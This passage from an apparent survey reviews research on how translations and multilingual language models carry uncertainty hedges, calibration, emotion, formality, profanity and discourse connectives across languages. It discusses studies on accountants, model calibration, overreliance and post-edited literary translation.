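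A different reading in translation has two possible causes, the new words and the new readers. Doupnik and Richter (2000), in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, separated them by comparing three groups, who gave each term from the international standards a percentage:

- American accountants reading English
- German-speaking accountants reading English
- German-speaking accountants reading the German translation

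The first two groups read the same words, so Doupnik and Richter attribute any difference between their ratings to language and culture. The two groups differed on nine of the 16 English terms, and the German speakers usually gave the lower number. The second and third groups differ only in the words they read, and their ratings differed for four pairs of terms. All four pairs were at the ends of the scale, and in each the German term suggested a more extreme probability than the English term it translated. Among 31 people who rated both versions, ratings differed for eight pairs, and the German term was always rated as more extreme.

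These two effects can cancel out. In Doupnik and Richter's figures, American accountants put "virtually certain" at 91.75%, while German-speaking accountants put it at 86.24%. The German translation, *so gut wie sicher* ("as good as certain"), got 91.87%, so it gives German readers almost exactly the impression that the English gives Americans. Yet a German accountant asked to compare the two phrases would probably say that the translation was too strong. This is a problem for any test that relies on bilinguals to judge whether a translation preserves a hedge, because they may read one of the two languages as outsiders do.

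The German standards translated "no longer probable" in three ways. Doupnik and Richter found that readers in their study assigned different probabilities to the three phrases, and only *voraussichtlich nicht mehr* ("presumably no longer") matched what Americans understood by the English. A translator who varies the wording for style could therefore change when the rule applies.

Doupnik and Richter found that the effect of language and culture was the more widespread of the two, but some of it may come from reading in a foreign language. *Foreign language effect in accounting uncertainty expressions* (2023) reports two experiments in which people interpreted such terms differently when reading in a foreign language rather than their native one. The German-speaking accountants who read English might have given different numbers if English had been their first language, even with the same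 professional culture.

### What this means for machine translation

The tests of "may", "must" and "should" described earlier give only indirect evidence of whether language models keep hedges, because they don't measure how sure a translation sounds to readers.

In the German studies, professional translations of shareholder letters left out many English hedges, so a system trained on such translations may learn to leave them out too.

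A direct test would follow each hedge from source to translation and record whether the model kept, weakened, strengthened or dropped it, counting hedges in forecasts separately from those used for politeness. Professional translators should translate the same texts for comparison, since they do not keep every hedge either. Native readers could then estimate the probability each forecast expresses, as the accountants did. If English readers put a forecast at 70% and German readers put its translation at about 70%, the translation would be faithful, whatever its wording.

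### 560 expressions in seven languages

When a model answers a question itself, there is no source text to compare with, so researchers need to know what its phrases suggest to readers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected ratings in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. They used the same 100 multiple-choice questions in each language. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote many versions of each correct answer at different levels of certainty, such as "I can say with certainty that it's b" or "I guess d". The researchers selected 560 of these answers, 80 per language, with 20 at each of four levels from "lowest" to "high".

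Ten native speakers of each language rated the answers. They judged how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was to be right, ignoring whether it was right. Each rater gave a lowest and a highest percentage, so "I am quite sure the answer is A" might get 60% to 90%. After removing raters who failed an attention check, the researchers had about 5,000 judgments, with seven to ten raters per language.

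The attention check may have made the differences between languages look smaller than they are. It excluded raters whose range for a confident phrase reached below 40%, or whose range for a doubtful one reached above 60%. Careless raters can give such answers, but so can careful raters from a community that hears less doubt in a hedge. Three of the ten Hindi raters failed the check, and the seven who remained still gave doubtful phrases unusually high values.

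#### From ranges to a curve

Terranova and colleagues argue that a phrase such as "probably" has no single value, so they fit a curve to each expression. They use the beta distribution, which lives on the range from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, α and β, set where the curve peaks and how wide it is. Its height at a probability *x* is proportional to

x^(α−1) · (1 − x)^(β−1)

and its mean is α / (α + β). For a rater who gave the range from *l* to *u*, the researchers calculate the share *p* of the curve that lies between those two points. A computer then searches for the α and β that make the sum of log *p* over all raters as large as possible, which is the same as making the product of the shares as large as possible.

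Suppose three raters give 60–90, 50–80 and 70–90 for the same phrase. The table compares three candidate curves.

| Curve | Mean | Share in 60–90 | Share in 50–80 | Share in 70–90 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2, β = 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| α = 6, β = 2 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| α = 600, β = 200 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second curve does better than the first because it is centred where the raters put the phrase. The third, a narrow spike at 0.75, does best because all three ranges include 0.75 and nearly all of the spike falls inside each of them. Whenever the raters' ranges all overlap, this method favours ever narrower curves within the overlap. Three people who all answered "somewhere between 40 and 90" would also produce a spike, even though each found the phrase very vague. The paper describes no rule that would prevent this.

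The width of a fitted curve is therefore a poor measure of how vague a phrase is. The curve's centre should be more reliable, because it must lie where the ranges overlap.

In 11% of cases, the raters' ranges fell into separate groups, usually because one person disagreed with the rest. This happened most often in Japanese, at 25% of expressions, where raters disagreed about double hedges like "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some took these to express almost no confidence and others low to moderate confidence, so an average would describe neither group's reading.

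#### Where the languages differ

The differences between languages were largest for the most doubtful and the most confident phrases. The table gives the size of the effect on a scale from 0 (language is unrelated to the ratings) to 1, and the number of language pairs with a statistically significant difference.

| Intended certainty | Effect size (ε²) | Pairs that differ, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.391 | 10 |
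| Low | 0.207 | 8 |
| Moderate | 0.135 | 2 |
| High | 0.363 | 8 |

At the lowest level, Italian and Hindi raters heard more confidence than raters of the other five languages. At the highest level, Japanese raters heard less confidence than all the others. In the middle, only English and Italian raters differed from Japanese raters. This resembles the accountants' results, where the translated terms also differed most clearly at the ends of the scale.

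The resemblance is only partial, because the 560 expressions do not seem to be translations of one another. GPT-5 mini wrote them separately for each language. A model then polished them to sound more natural, under instructions that also varied by language. For Japanese, for instance, it had to avoid stiff or cold refusals. The low Japanese ratings therefore have at least two possible explanations. Japanese readers may hear less confidence in a phrase that means "I'm certain", or GPT-5 mini may write weaker phrases when asked for a confident answer in Japanese. The second explanation would not help a translator decide how to render "I'm certain", because it concerns only the model's Japanese.

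Another problem is that only seven to ten people rated all the phrases in each language, so a few who set the slider high could raise the values for the whole language. Including fixed statements of complete certainty and complete ignorance, like those in the worked test of *yo creo*, would have helped to separate differences in how people use the slider from differences in how they understand hedges. The ratings show that it would be unsafe to use one table of values for "probably" and its dictionary equivalents across languages. They are much weaker evidence that Italians in general hear more confidence in a hedge than Germans do.

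### Better calibration in English

*Calibration* is the match between how sure an answer sounds and how often such answers are right. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 answers sound 90% sure and 45 of them (75%) are right, while 40 answers sound 50% sure and 24 of them (60%) are right. The gaps are 15 and 10 points, and the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13 points.

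Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. They read each model's confidence in four ways:

- the probability that the model assigned internally to its chosen letter
- how often it gave the same answer in ten attempts
- a percentage that it stated
- a phrase such as "possibly c"

Each phrase's numerical score was the average rating of the most similar phrases that people had rated in that language.

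The models' internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by their verbal phrases and then their stated percentages. Users see only the phrases and percentages. The models seem to lose information about their own uncertainty when they express it in words or numbers. Some gave less than 25% confidence in an answer chosen from four options, which is below the accuracy expected from random guessing.

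Averaged over models and methods, calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French. This is partly because the models answered more questions correctly in English, and a model that is usually right has fewer chances to be overconfident. But when the researchers controlled for accuracy, language still predicted calibration. The remaining effect was very clear for phrases, where a language's score depends on both the model's choice of words and the raters' reading of them. If Italian raters hear more confidence in weak phrases than German raters do, a model that hedges a wrong answer will look more overconfident in Italian than in German. The raters' readings can't explain all the differences, though, because languages also differed on the internal probabilities, which involve no phrases.

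Multiple-choice questions are an unusual setting for studying hedging. When five of the models answered without seeing any options, they were right only 25% of the time, and the calibration error for their phrases of certainty and doubt was 49 points. With so few right answers, most of that error must be overconfidence. These models were fairly small, and calibration improved with size, so the largest current models may well do better. The gap between English and other languages appeared in all five model families.

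### Relying on confident answers

A model that sounds too sure does harm only if people believe it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured both how overconfident models sound and how much people rely on them. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, all released in 2024 and now well behind the best models, so the error rates are out of date. The method and the findings on readers' behaviour are of more lasting interest.

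The models answered 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, three times each, and added a comment to each answer, such as "It must be C" or "It could be D". Raters classed GPT-4o's comments as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings did the same for Llama's. GPT-4o's comments matched the patterns that linguists have described for each language. In Japanese, 59% of its comments were weak. Strong comments made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin.

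Some of this depends on how the raters labelled a few common phrases. They rated the Japanese for "I think it's X" as weak, but the French *je pense que c'est X* and the German *ich denke, dass es X ist* as moderate. The phrases may really differ in strength. But the German raters also labelled *Es ist wahrscheinlich X* ("It is probably X") weak, whereas Doupnik and Richter's accountants gave *wahrscheinlich* about the same probability as Americans gave "likely", around 71%. Rathi and colleagues had only three raters per language, and their agreement was modest, so the label for any single phrase is not very reliable.

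To measure reliance, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilinguals for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Malawi is, in English and 30 in the other language. The start of an AI's reply, for instance "It is most likely", appeared below each question without the answer. Participants chose between using the AI's response and looking the answer up later.

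The researchers then multiplied two rates:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers that people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o in English, this is 66.34% × 11.26% = 7.47%. In Japanese, it is 78.91% × 14.85% = 11.72%.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely on a confident answer | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o's confident answers are wrong | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
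| **Risk, GPT-4o** | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| **Risk, Llama 3.1 70B** | 23.64% | 23.36% | 41.10% | 41.93% |
| **Risk, Llama 3.1 8B** | 25.20% | 34.19% | 47.53% | 54.95% |

GPT-4o's risk in Japanese was 1.57 times its risk in English. Readers' reliance on the model was 1.19 times as high and its error rate was 1.32 times as high, so errors contributed more to the gap than reliance did.

Nobody observed these risks directly, because the error rates come from an exam-style test covering 57 subjects and the reliance rates come from geography trivia. People might rely more or less readily on a medical answer than on one about a capital city. Multiplying the rates also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as on right ones. That necessarily held in the experiment, since participants never saw an answer, but users who know something about the topic will catch some of the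 mistakes.

The error rates also have problems. GPT-4o added a usable comment to only 29% of its English answers, compared with 77% in Japanese and 89% in French, and the researchers discarded the rest. If it skipped the comment more often on certain kinds of question, the languages are being compared on different mixes of questions. The sample answers in the prompt also expressed certainty and doubt in random order, which did little to encourage the model to save strong phrases for questions it could answer. A model that chose its own phrases might do better, or it might not hedge at all.

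The risk also covers only answers that sound confident and doesn't account for how often a model gives them. Multiplying it by the share of comments that were strong gives a risk per commented answer of about 3.1% in English (42% × 7.47%) and 5.1% in German (53% × 9.55%). In Japanese, it is at most 4.8%, because no more than 41% of the comments were strong. By this measure, the risk is slightly higher in German than in Japanese. But people also rely on hedged answers that are wrong, and the Japanese speakers did this more in Japanese than in English.

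### Why Japanese readers seem to disagree

Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese raters gave confident phrases lower values than raters of any other language did. Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese speakers relied on confident answers more than any other group. These findings seem at odds, because people would be expected to trust a speaker less when the speaker sounds less sure to them.

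Terranova's raters said how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was, while Rathi's participants said what they would do. Someone can judge a pharmacist's "I think so" to be perhaps 70% sure and still take the advice, or recognise complete confidence in a stranger's "definitely" and look it up anyway. The decision depends on the speaker's apparent confidence, how much the listener trusts the speaker, and how much trouble it is to check.

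Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that readers discount them, which is the reasoning behind the invented languages A and B. Discounting would explain why people relied more on weak phrases in Japanese. It fits the results for strong phrases less well, because a plainly confident phrase should stand out where hedging is normal. If the explanation is right, Japanese raters should also hear more confidence in doubtful phrases than English raters do, but Terranova and colleagues found no significant difference of that kind at the lowest level.

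General trust in a model that writes Japanese doesn't quite explain the higher reliance either. Such trust should also raise reliance on plain answers such as "The answer is", but Rathi and colleagues report the increase only for answers with a marker of certainty or doubt.

The two studies also used different phrases and participants. Terranova's phrases came from GPT-5 mini, and most of Rathi's came from GPT-4o. Rathi's participants were bilinguals with advanced English, and some were presumably reading English as a foreign language, which can change how people interpret words for uncertainty. The English reliance rate in the table averages all three bilingual groups, so it includes French and German speakers who don't speak Japanese. The comparison within the Japanese group avoids this last problem, since it covers only people who speak Japanese, and they relied more in Japanese than in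 English.

Terranova's question is the right one for judging a court interpreter, because the court needs to know how sure the witness sounds. Rathi's question is closer to what a company offering medical information in Japanese needs to know, which is what patients will do with that information. Asking the same Japanese readers both questions about the same phrases would show whether they hear less confidence but rely on the answer anyway, or whether the results differ only because the two groups read different phrases.

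## Emotion, politeness and formality in translation

The tone of a message depends on which emotion the speaker expresses, how strongly they express it, and how formal or deferential they are. Suppose a tenant writes to a landlord, "I'm annoyed that the heating is still off." A translator could change one of these and leave the other two much as they were:

- Emotion: "I'm worried that the heating is still off."
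- Intensity: "I'm furious that the heating is still off."
- Formality: "Sir, I am annoyed that the heating remains off."

A tenant's message that the heating is off can sound worried in one translation and furious in another, and the landlord may respond to the first with reassurance and to the second with an apology. Researchers measure emotion, politeness and formality with different tools, and a tool that detects a change in one can easily miss a change in another.

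### Counting emotion words in a novel

Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, compared seven Italian versions of 121 short passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*: the published human translation, one translation each by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral, and those three translations after correction by professional literary translators (post-editing). The two GPT models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

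The main tool was an *emotion lexicon*, a list of words linked to emotions. Its compilers asked Italian speakers for five words for each of eight basic emotions, such as joy and fear, then used the answers to find more words. Each word has a score for how closely it resembles the typical words for each emotion. Castaldo and colleagues calculated *density*, the share of content words that are on the list, and *intensity*, the average score of those words.

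The human translation had the most matches per word (last column below), and post-editing brought the machine versions closer to it. The raw counts suggest that the differences were small.

| Version | Words | On the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2,218 | 738 | 33.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2,175 | 718 | 33.0% |
| GPT-3.5, post-edited | 2,279 | 745 | 32.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2,190 | 717 | 32.7% |
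| GPT-4, post-edited | 2,232 | 728 | 32.6% |
| Mistral | 2,026 | 636 | 31.4% |
| Mistral, post-edited | 2,253 | 731 | 32.4% |

Only Mistral stands out, and its translation is also 9% shorter than the human one. By this calculation, post-editing helped Mistral and moved the two GPT versions very slightly away from the human translation. Density is calculated sentence by sentence from content words, so it may not give the same result, but an effect that depends on how the words are counted is not strong.

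Post-editing raised emotional intensity sharply for GPT-4 and slightly for GPT-3.5, and lowered it for Mistral. Castaldo and colleagues also took the 20 most intense sentences in the human translation and counted how many had a similar intensity in each other version. The count was five for GPT-3.5 and six each for GPT-4 and Mistral. After post-editing, the counts were eight, seven and four respectively. (The percentages printed beside these counts fit a total of 13 sentences, not 20.) Castaldo and colleagues suggest that translators working on Mistral's poor output were too busy fixing errors to attend to emotion. That is plausible, but the counts changed by only one to three sentences.

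Choosing the sentences by their score in the human translation also makes every other version look flat. A second human translator would probably score lower on many of the same sentences, because the first translator's word choices put them in the top 20. The researchers also did not measure the emotion in Atwood's English, so a machine that followed her closely would look too restrained if the published translator had heightened the emotion. Even the professionals' corrections moved away from the published version on some measures. For example, post-editing lowered the GPT-3.5 version's COMET score, measured against the published translation, from 0.82 to 0.78.

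Post-editing thus restored the human profile only in part, and the human profile belongs to one translator.

A second experiment found a shift in the opposite direction. Castaldo and colleagues took a million words and punctuation marks of Italian science fiction from Wattpad, a site where amateurs publish stories, and had two small systems translate them into English. Both English versions contained significantly more emotion words than the Italian. This may be partly an artefact of the lexicon used to count those words, which was built for English and later adapted to other languages. If the Italian list misses more words than the English one, any translation into English will seem to gain emotion. Comparing the two systems with each other avoids this problem, since both translated into English. They differed most on the most emotional passages, though the differences were modest overall.

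### What a word count misses

The intensity score averages over eight emotions, so a vague word can score higher than a plainly angry one. For example, a word that scores 0.9 for anger and 0.1 for each of the other seven emotions averages 0.2, while a word that scores 0.3 for all eight averages 0.3. Replacing the first word with the second would raise the sentence's measured intensity. Swapping a fearful word for an angry one could leave the score unchanged. The scores also measure how typical a word is of an emotion, which is different from how strong the emotion is. "Angry" may well be more typical of anger than "livid".

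A text can also express emotion without emotion words. "She laid two places at the table, then put one away" expresses grief through understatement. A translator who adds "sadly" raises the density of emotion words and spoils the understatement. Rhythm can also convey emotion. "He knocked. He waited. He knocked again." is tenser than a single smooth sentence with the same verbs.

Counting emotion words can misclassify irony, because "Oh, lovely, another flat tyre" counts as joy. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) gives an example of how translation can lose irony. The English message, "I am glad that you agree", is sarcastic and passes between two female friends. Without that background, Google's Gemma 3 wrote *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*, which is flat in tone, uses the formal "you", and leaves the writer's gender open. When the researchers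 described the situation, it wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*, roughly "Oh, great that you agree, in the end". Both translations contain a happy word, so a lexicon could hardly distinguish them.

According to the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), scale alone does not guarantee that a model will recognise sarcasm that depends on culture or context. A translator also has to help readers of the translation recognise the sarcasm.

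### Emotion labels after a round trip

An *emotion classifier* is a model trained to label whole texts with emotions, so in principle it can use more than single words. In *Beyond Semantics*, Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026) used classifiers to test three small models (EuroLLM, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2), each with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The models translated 7,386 English Reddit comments into German, French, Spanish, Italian or Polish and then back into English. People had already labelled the comments with 22 emotions, such as gratitude, fear and remorse.

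Wiśniewski and Czudy compared how well the classifiers recovered these labels before and after the round trip. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most cases of an emotion and raises few false alarms. Averaged over the five languages, the score fell by 2.9 to 4.9 points out of 100, depending on the model, prompt and classifier. For the best combination, which used EuroLLM, the score fell from 56.1 to 54.8 when the text was translated through Spanish and to 52.1 when it was translated through Polish.

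Scores for some emotions fell much more. In the worst cases, the score for desire fell by 21.8 points, fear by 17.5 and anger by 15.7. Even in the best combination, the score for anger fell by 8 to 11 points in every language.

A starting score of 56.1 means the classifier often disagreed with the human labels even before translation. If it mislabels a comment both before and after translation, a real change in emotion can go unnoticed. The classifiers were trained on Reddit comments, so they might also mislabel a translation that replaces slang with more standard language, even if it preserves the emotion.

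#### Asking the model to preserve emotion

A second prompt asked the models to focus on preserving "the emotions, tone, and intensity of the original text". This improved EuroLLM's score by at most about a tenth of a point, while Aya and Gemma did slightly worse. Wiśniewski and Czudy suggest that the models already take emotion into account when they translate.

The emotional prompt hardly affected which emotion a classifier detected, but it changed the wording of between 27.5% and 71.1% of the texts, depending on the model and language. Gemma translated one comment as "Good luck! Hang in there!" under the plain prompt and as "Go get 'em, tiger! You got this!" under the emotional one. These differ a good deal in tone, but a classifier could reasonably give them the same label. The labels mostly capture only the first of the three things the prompt asked for, so the prompt might still affect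 intensity, for better or worse.

### Whether the two studies disagree

Castaldo and colleagues conclude that machines preserve an author's voice only to a limited extent, while Wiśniewski and Czudy describe the models they tested as robust. Both studies found small average differences, so their numbers conflict less than their conclusions.

The two studies also measured different things. A literary translation can use fewer or weaker emotion words while every sentence keeps its main emotion, which would lower the density and intensity scores but leave the labels unchanged. The novel was translated one way, into Italian, and compared with another translation, while the Reddit comments were translated back into English and compared with people's judgments of the originals. The emotion in a comment such as "Thank you so much!" is also far more obvious than in most sentences in a novel.

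Human judgments can be less favourable than lexicon or classifier scores. Wiśniewski and Czudy cite a 2023 study of emotional microblog posts in which Google Translate failed to preserve the emotion in more than half of its translations between Chinese and English. Google Translate has changed since then, and the posts were hard to translate. To find out whether the measures or the texts explain the difference, researchers would need to score the same translations with both methods and ask readers what emotion they perceive and how strong it is.

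### When grammar forces a choice

A translator from English often has to choose a level of politeness. German has two common words for "you", *du* and *Sie*, and Bangla has three. *BanglaSocialBench* (2026) explains that *apni*, *tumi* and *tui* express different degrees of respect, equality and intimacy. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), systems translating from English often produce Japanese that is too casual, or misuse honorifics, unless something explicitly controls the formality.

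*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* tested ten translation set-ups, including the Gemini 3.1 Pro one described earlier, on 5,624 scenarios from film and television subtitles. The table gives the average percentage of checklist items that a model judge marked as met. Social fit includes honorifics, and the last column shows how much lower the social fit score is than the meaning score.

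| Target language | Meaning | Tone and purpose | Social fit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 83.2 | 66.8 | 55.6 | 27.6 |
| Arabic | 69.9 | 56.8 | 51.4 | 18.5 |
| Indonesian | 84.4 | 75.1 | 66.0 | 18.4 |
| Bengali | 85.3 | 71.7 | 67.9 | 17.4 |

All ten set-ups did best on meaning and worst on social fit. In one example, an Indonesian speaker tells Zhiya that they can't change the past. Google Translate's Korean conveys this accurately but uses a formal verb ending, and the judge found it too cold. The translation passed only two of 23 checks, which suggests that a single misjudged tone can make a translation fail many overlapping checks.

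Scores probably fall less from meaning to social fit than the table shows. Native speakers checked a sample of the judge's decisions, and the researchers used their answers to adjust the scores. The overall score for Korean rose from 61% to 80%, and the adjustments were larger for tone and social fit than for meaning. But the native speakers didn't see the source text, so they could have missed warmth or deference that the translator had dropped.

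Where grammar marks politeness, a simple program can help a model judge it. *LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, found that model judges confused two neighbouring Korean speech levels, *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Adding an automatic check of verb endings raised agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94. The program can only check whether a sentence uses a specified level, so a person or model still has to decide which level suits the situation.

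### Telling the model who is speaking to whom

When the prompt doesn't specify a level of formality, models seem to guess it partly from the setting. Merx and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B translate English conversations into several languages without specifying one. The table shows what percentage of the translations with a clear marker of formality were formal.

| | Chat | Telephone | Call centre |
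|---|---|---|---|
| German | 10.6 | 9.9 | 78.0 |
| Spanish | 2.7 | 6.2 | 56.3 |
| French | 65.8 | 59.7 | 95.3 |
| Hindi | 68.2 | 51.8 | 95.0 |
| Japanese | 36.8 | 26.7 | 69.9 |

A user chatting in French therefore gets the formal version about two thirds of the time, which will often be wrong between friends. When asked for a formal or informal translation, Gemma used the requested form 95% of the time across eight languages, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% figure again excludes translations without a clear marker.

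Describing the situation without naming a level of formality worked almost as well, at 93.1%, but only after Merx and colleagues replaced one scenario, a public forum discussion between two people who had just met. They had expected it to produce formal language, but Gemma was formal in 89.8% of cases in Hindi, 72.3% in Japanese, 7.4% in German and 2.1% in Spanish. The researchers argue that the model was following each language's conventions for talking to strangers online. If so, a test that requires the same level of formality in every language would penalise good translations.

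They also had a model judge score how well translations suited their purpose, from 0 to 100. For the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, instructions about the audience and tone raised the average score across five languages from 74.2 to 85.4. For the 27-billion-parameter version, conversation and social media gained most, while how-to texts gained little. The score seems to capture something besides accuracy. A Khmer speaker gave one translation 100 for meaning and 50 for suitability, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

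The instructions about audience probably helped more than the request to preserve emotion because they supplied missing information. "I am glad that you agree" doesn't reveal that the writer is being sarcastic to a friend, and telling the model to "preserve the emotions" doesn't supply that context. The scoring also favoured the audience instructions because the judge assessed translations against them.

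Model size also matters. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 translated into the wrong language or not at all in 7.0% of Javanese cases without instructions and 45.5% with them. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, a detailed brief on the situation and the two cultures raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on difficult scenarios from 40.3% to 75.2%, but it raised the score of Tiny Aya, a small model, only from 25.9% to 30.2%.

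A translation that suits its audience may misrepresent the speaker. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) includes a prompt instructing GPT-4.5 to translate an email from an American subordinate to a Japanese supervisor according to Japanese norms. If the email is brusque, the translation could make its writer sound respectful. The sender may want that, but such a translation would be poor evidence in a dispute about workplace conduct. Adding politeness to testimony is also a problem, since mock jurors thought better of witnesses whose interpreted answers included "sir". A safer prompt would give the model the speakers' roles and instruct it to preserve any rudeness in the original.

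### Insults and profanity

Human translators often tone down swearing, so published translations are a poor standard for judging how faithfully a model translates it. Zhao, Chersoni and colleagues (2025), in *Translating vulgar language in video game localization*, found that the English version of the Chinese game *Black Myth: Wukong* was less offensive overall than the original. *A comparison of Disney+ subtitles and ChatGPT-generated Indonesian translations* examined two films and found that the Disney+ subtitlers most often deleted English swear words, while ChatGPT most often replaced them with Indonesian taboo words. Revising the prompt had little effect on ChatGPT's approach.

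In that comparison, deletion counts as cultural sensitivity and ChatGPT's directness as a limitation. By the standard of pragmatic equivalence, directness could be the strength and deletion the limitation, if the Indonesian words shock Indonesian viewers about as much as the English ones shock English speakers. Testing that would require asking both groups.

Machine translation can weaken offensive language. Alshalan, Farghal and Haider (2025), in *Netflix versus Google Translate*, examined Arabic translations of 110 scatological expressions from *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Google Translate understated 91% of them, while Netflix understated 58% and left out another 15%. For translation from Arabic, *Human, ChatGPT and DeepSeek Translation of Arabic Taboo Expressions* found that both models tended to weaken or neutralise taboo expressions from Nawal El Saadawi's novel *Woman at Point Zero*,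 where they help to expose violence against women. According to the abstract, that study covered only 20 expressions.

Yet Google Translate did not soften slurs and hate speech when translating English subtitles into Italian, according to *Lost – or Filtered – in Translation*, a conference talk from July 2026. The different languages and kinds of offensive word may explain the contrast with Arabic. The system may also have learned from Arabic translations that people had already toned down. The talk also reports that early versions of Google's Gemini deflected or neutralised the hate speech, while the latest refused to complete the task.

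Whether a model refuses to translate a text can depend on details that have little to do with how offensive the text is. In Wiśniewski and Czudy's examples, Gemma responded to a plain prompt by replacing one comment with a warning that it was "a curse-laden and offensive phrase", but translated the swearing in full when asked to preserve emotion. It translated a joke about necrophilia under the plain prompt but refused when asked to preserve emotion. The target language can matter too. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated into Polish without trouble but triggered a content filter when the target was Czech. That test used models that are now several years old.

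Extra training can reduce such refusals. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compared an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one further trained on translation. Annotators checked a sample of texts that the ordinary version had refused and found that the further-trained version had translated all of them.

For a court hearing a harassment case, a softened insult is in one way worse than a refusal to translate, because it is harder to notice. After a refusal, the court knows that something is missing and can call an interpreter. If a model translates a threat meaning "I'll break your legs, you bastard" as "I'll hurt you, you bad man", someone who reads only the translation has no reason to check it.

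Automatic tests may also miss insults that become milder in translation. *Omnilingual MT* used a toxicity classifier to compare sources with their translations, and concluded that the systems it tested reliably preserved the toxicity of the source. But it flagged translations for added toxicity, so it was not designed to single out softened insults. Insults that contain no offensive word are even harder to catch. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), which tries to keep offensive expressions intact when translating Singapore's colloquial English, notes that implicit toxicity is difficult to detect and may be lost in translation.

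## The force of arguments and questions in translation

A translation can make a weaker case than the original even if it keeps the facts, hedges and insults. An argument's force depends on how one statement bears on the next, which writers often show with one short word.

### When "although" becomes "and"

Suppose a newspaper in a port city prints this argument:

> Although Councillor Berg represents the harbour district, she voted for the tunnel. The city should build it.

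A reader abroad may know nothing about the harbour district. "Although" is enough to suggest that people there dislike the tunnel, because writers use the word when one fact makes another surprising. Berg apparently went against her own voters, presumably because she thought the case for the tunnel was strong. Here is a translation with "and":

> Councillor Berg represents the harbour district, and she voted for the tunnel. The city should build it.

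Both facts remain, but the reader no longer has a reason to find the vote surprising. The reader may even think that the harbour wants the tunnel and that Berg was looking after her district.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose councillors whose district opposes a tunnel vote for it 50% of the time if it would be good for the city and 10% of the time if it would be bad. Councillors whose district wants it vote for a good tunnel 95% of the time and a bad one 85% of the time. A reader who starts with even odds that the tunnel is a good idea should then put the chance at

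- "although": 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10) ≈ 83%
- "and", if the reader thinks the harbour wants the tunnel: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%

A local reader would lose almost nothing from the missing connective, because they already know what people at the harbour think. The omission harms outsiders most, and they are also the most likely to need a translation.

"Although" marks a *concession*, in which the writer admits a fact that seems to count against a claim but still holds to the claim. A translator can keep the concession and still reverse the argument. A writer who calls a restaurant "good, although expensive" is recommending it, while one who calls it "good, but expensive", as in the earlier example, is arguing against it. Both words express contrast, so a check for contrast alone would miss the change.

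A speaker can also argue through emphasis and presupposition. "It was the driver who ran the red light" describes the same event as "The driver ran the red light", but suggests that somebody else, perhaps a cyclist, did not. A *presupposition* is an assumption built into a sentence. "When did you stop following the car?" presupposes that the witness was following it, while "Did you follow the car?" does not. A witness who answers the first question with "at about nine" has accepted the presupposition.

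### Connectives in human and machine translation

Human translators drop many connectives too, so a fair test of a machine needs a human baseline. *Investigating Explicitation of Discourse Connectives in Translation using Automatic Annotations* (Yung, Scholman and colleagues, 2023) used software to match connectives in European Parliament speeches with their counterparts in translation. Of 638 German connectives that expressed a comparison, mostly words like "but" and "however", 21.2% had no counterpart in the English and 32.1% became less specific. From English into German, the figures were 7.5% and 13.3%. German tends to mark such links more often than English, so translators into English may be following normal English usage.

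The losses are probably smaller than they look. Yung and colleagues count a connective as less specific if it can mark a wider range of relationships. The most common change of this kind, with 80 instances, was from *aber* ("but") to "however", which keeps the contrast. The software matched words correctly only about 90% of the time, so some of the connectives counted as missing may not be missing.

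Translators also add connectives. About a quarter of the comparison connectives in the German translations had no counterpart in the English originals. An added "however" can make an argument easier to follow, but it can also commit the author to a contrast they had left to the reader.

Older machine translation systems tended to leave out connectives, according to *Can Your Context-Aware MT System Pass the DiP Benchmark Tests?* (2020). Newer systems produce plenty of them, but perhaps not the same ones as people. In *Machine-Translated Language as a Distinctive Translational Variety*, Niu, Jiang and Liu (2026) found that in academic abstracts and government documents, machine translations favoured additive connectives, such as "and", while texts that people had written or translated favoured causal ones, such as "because". For most types of connective, language models did not differ significantly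 from older neural translation systems.

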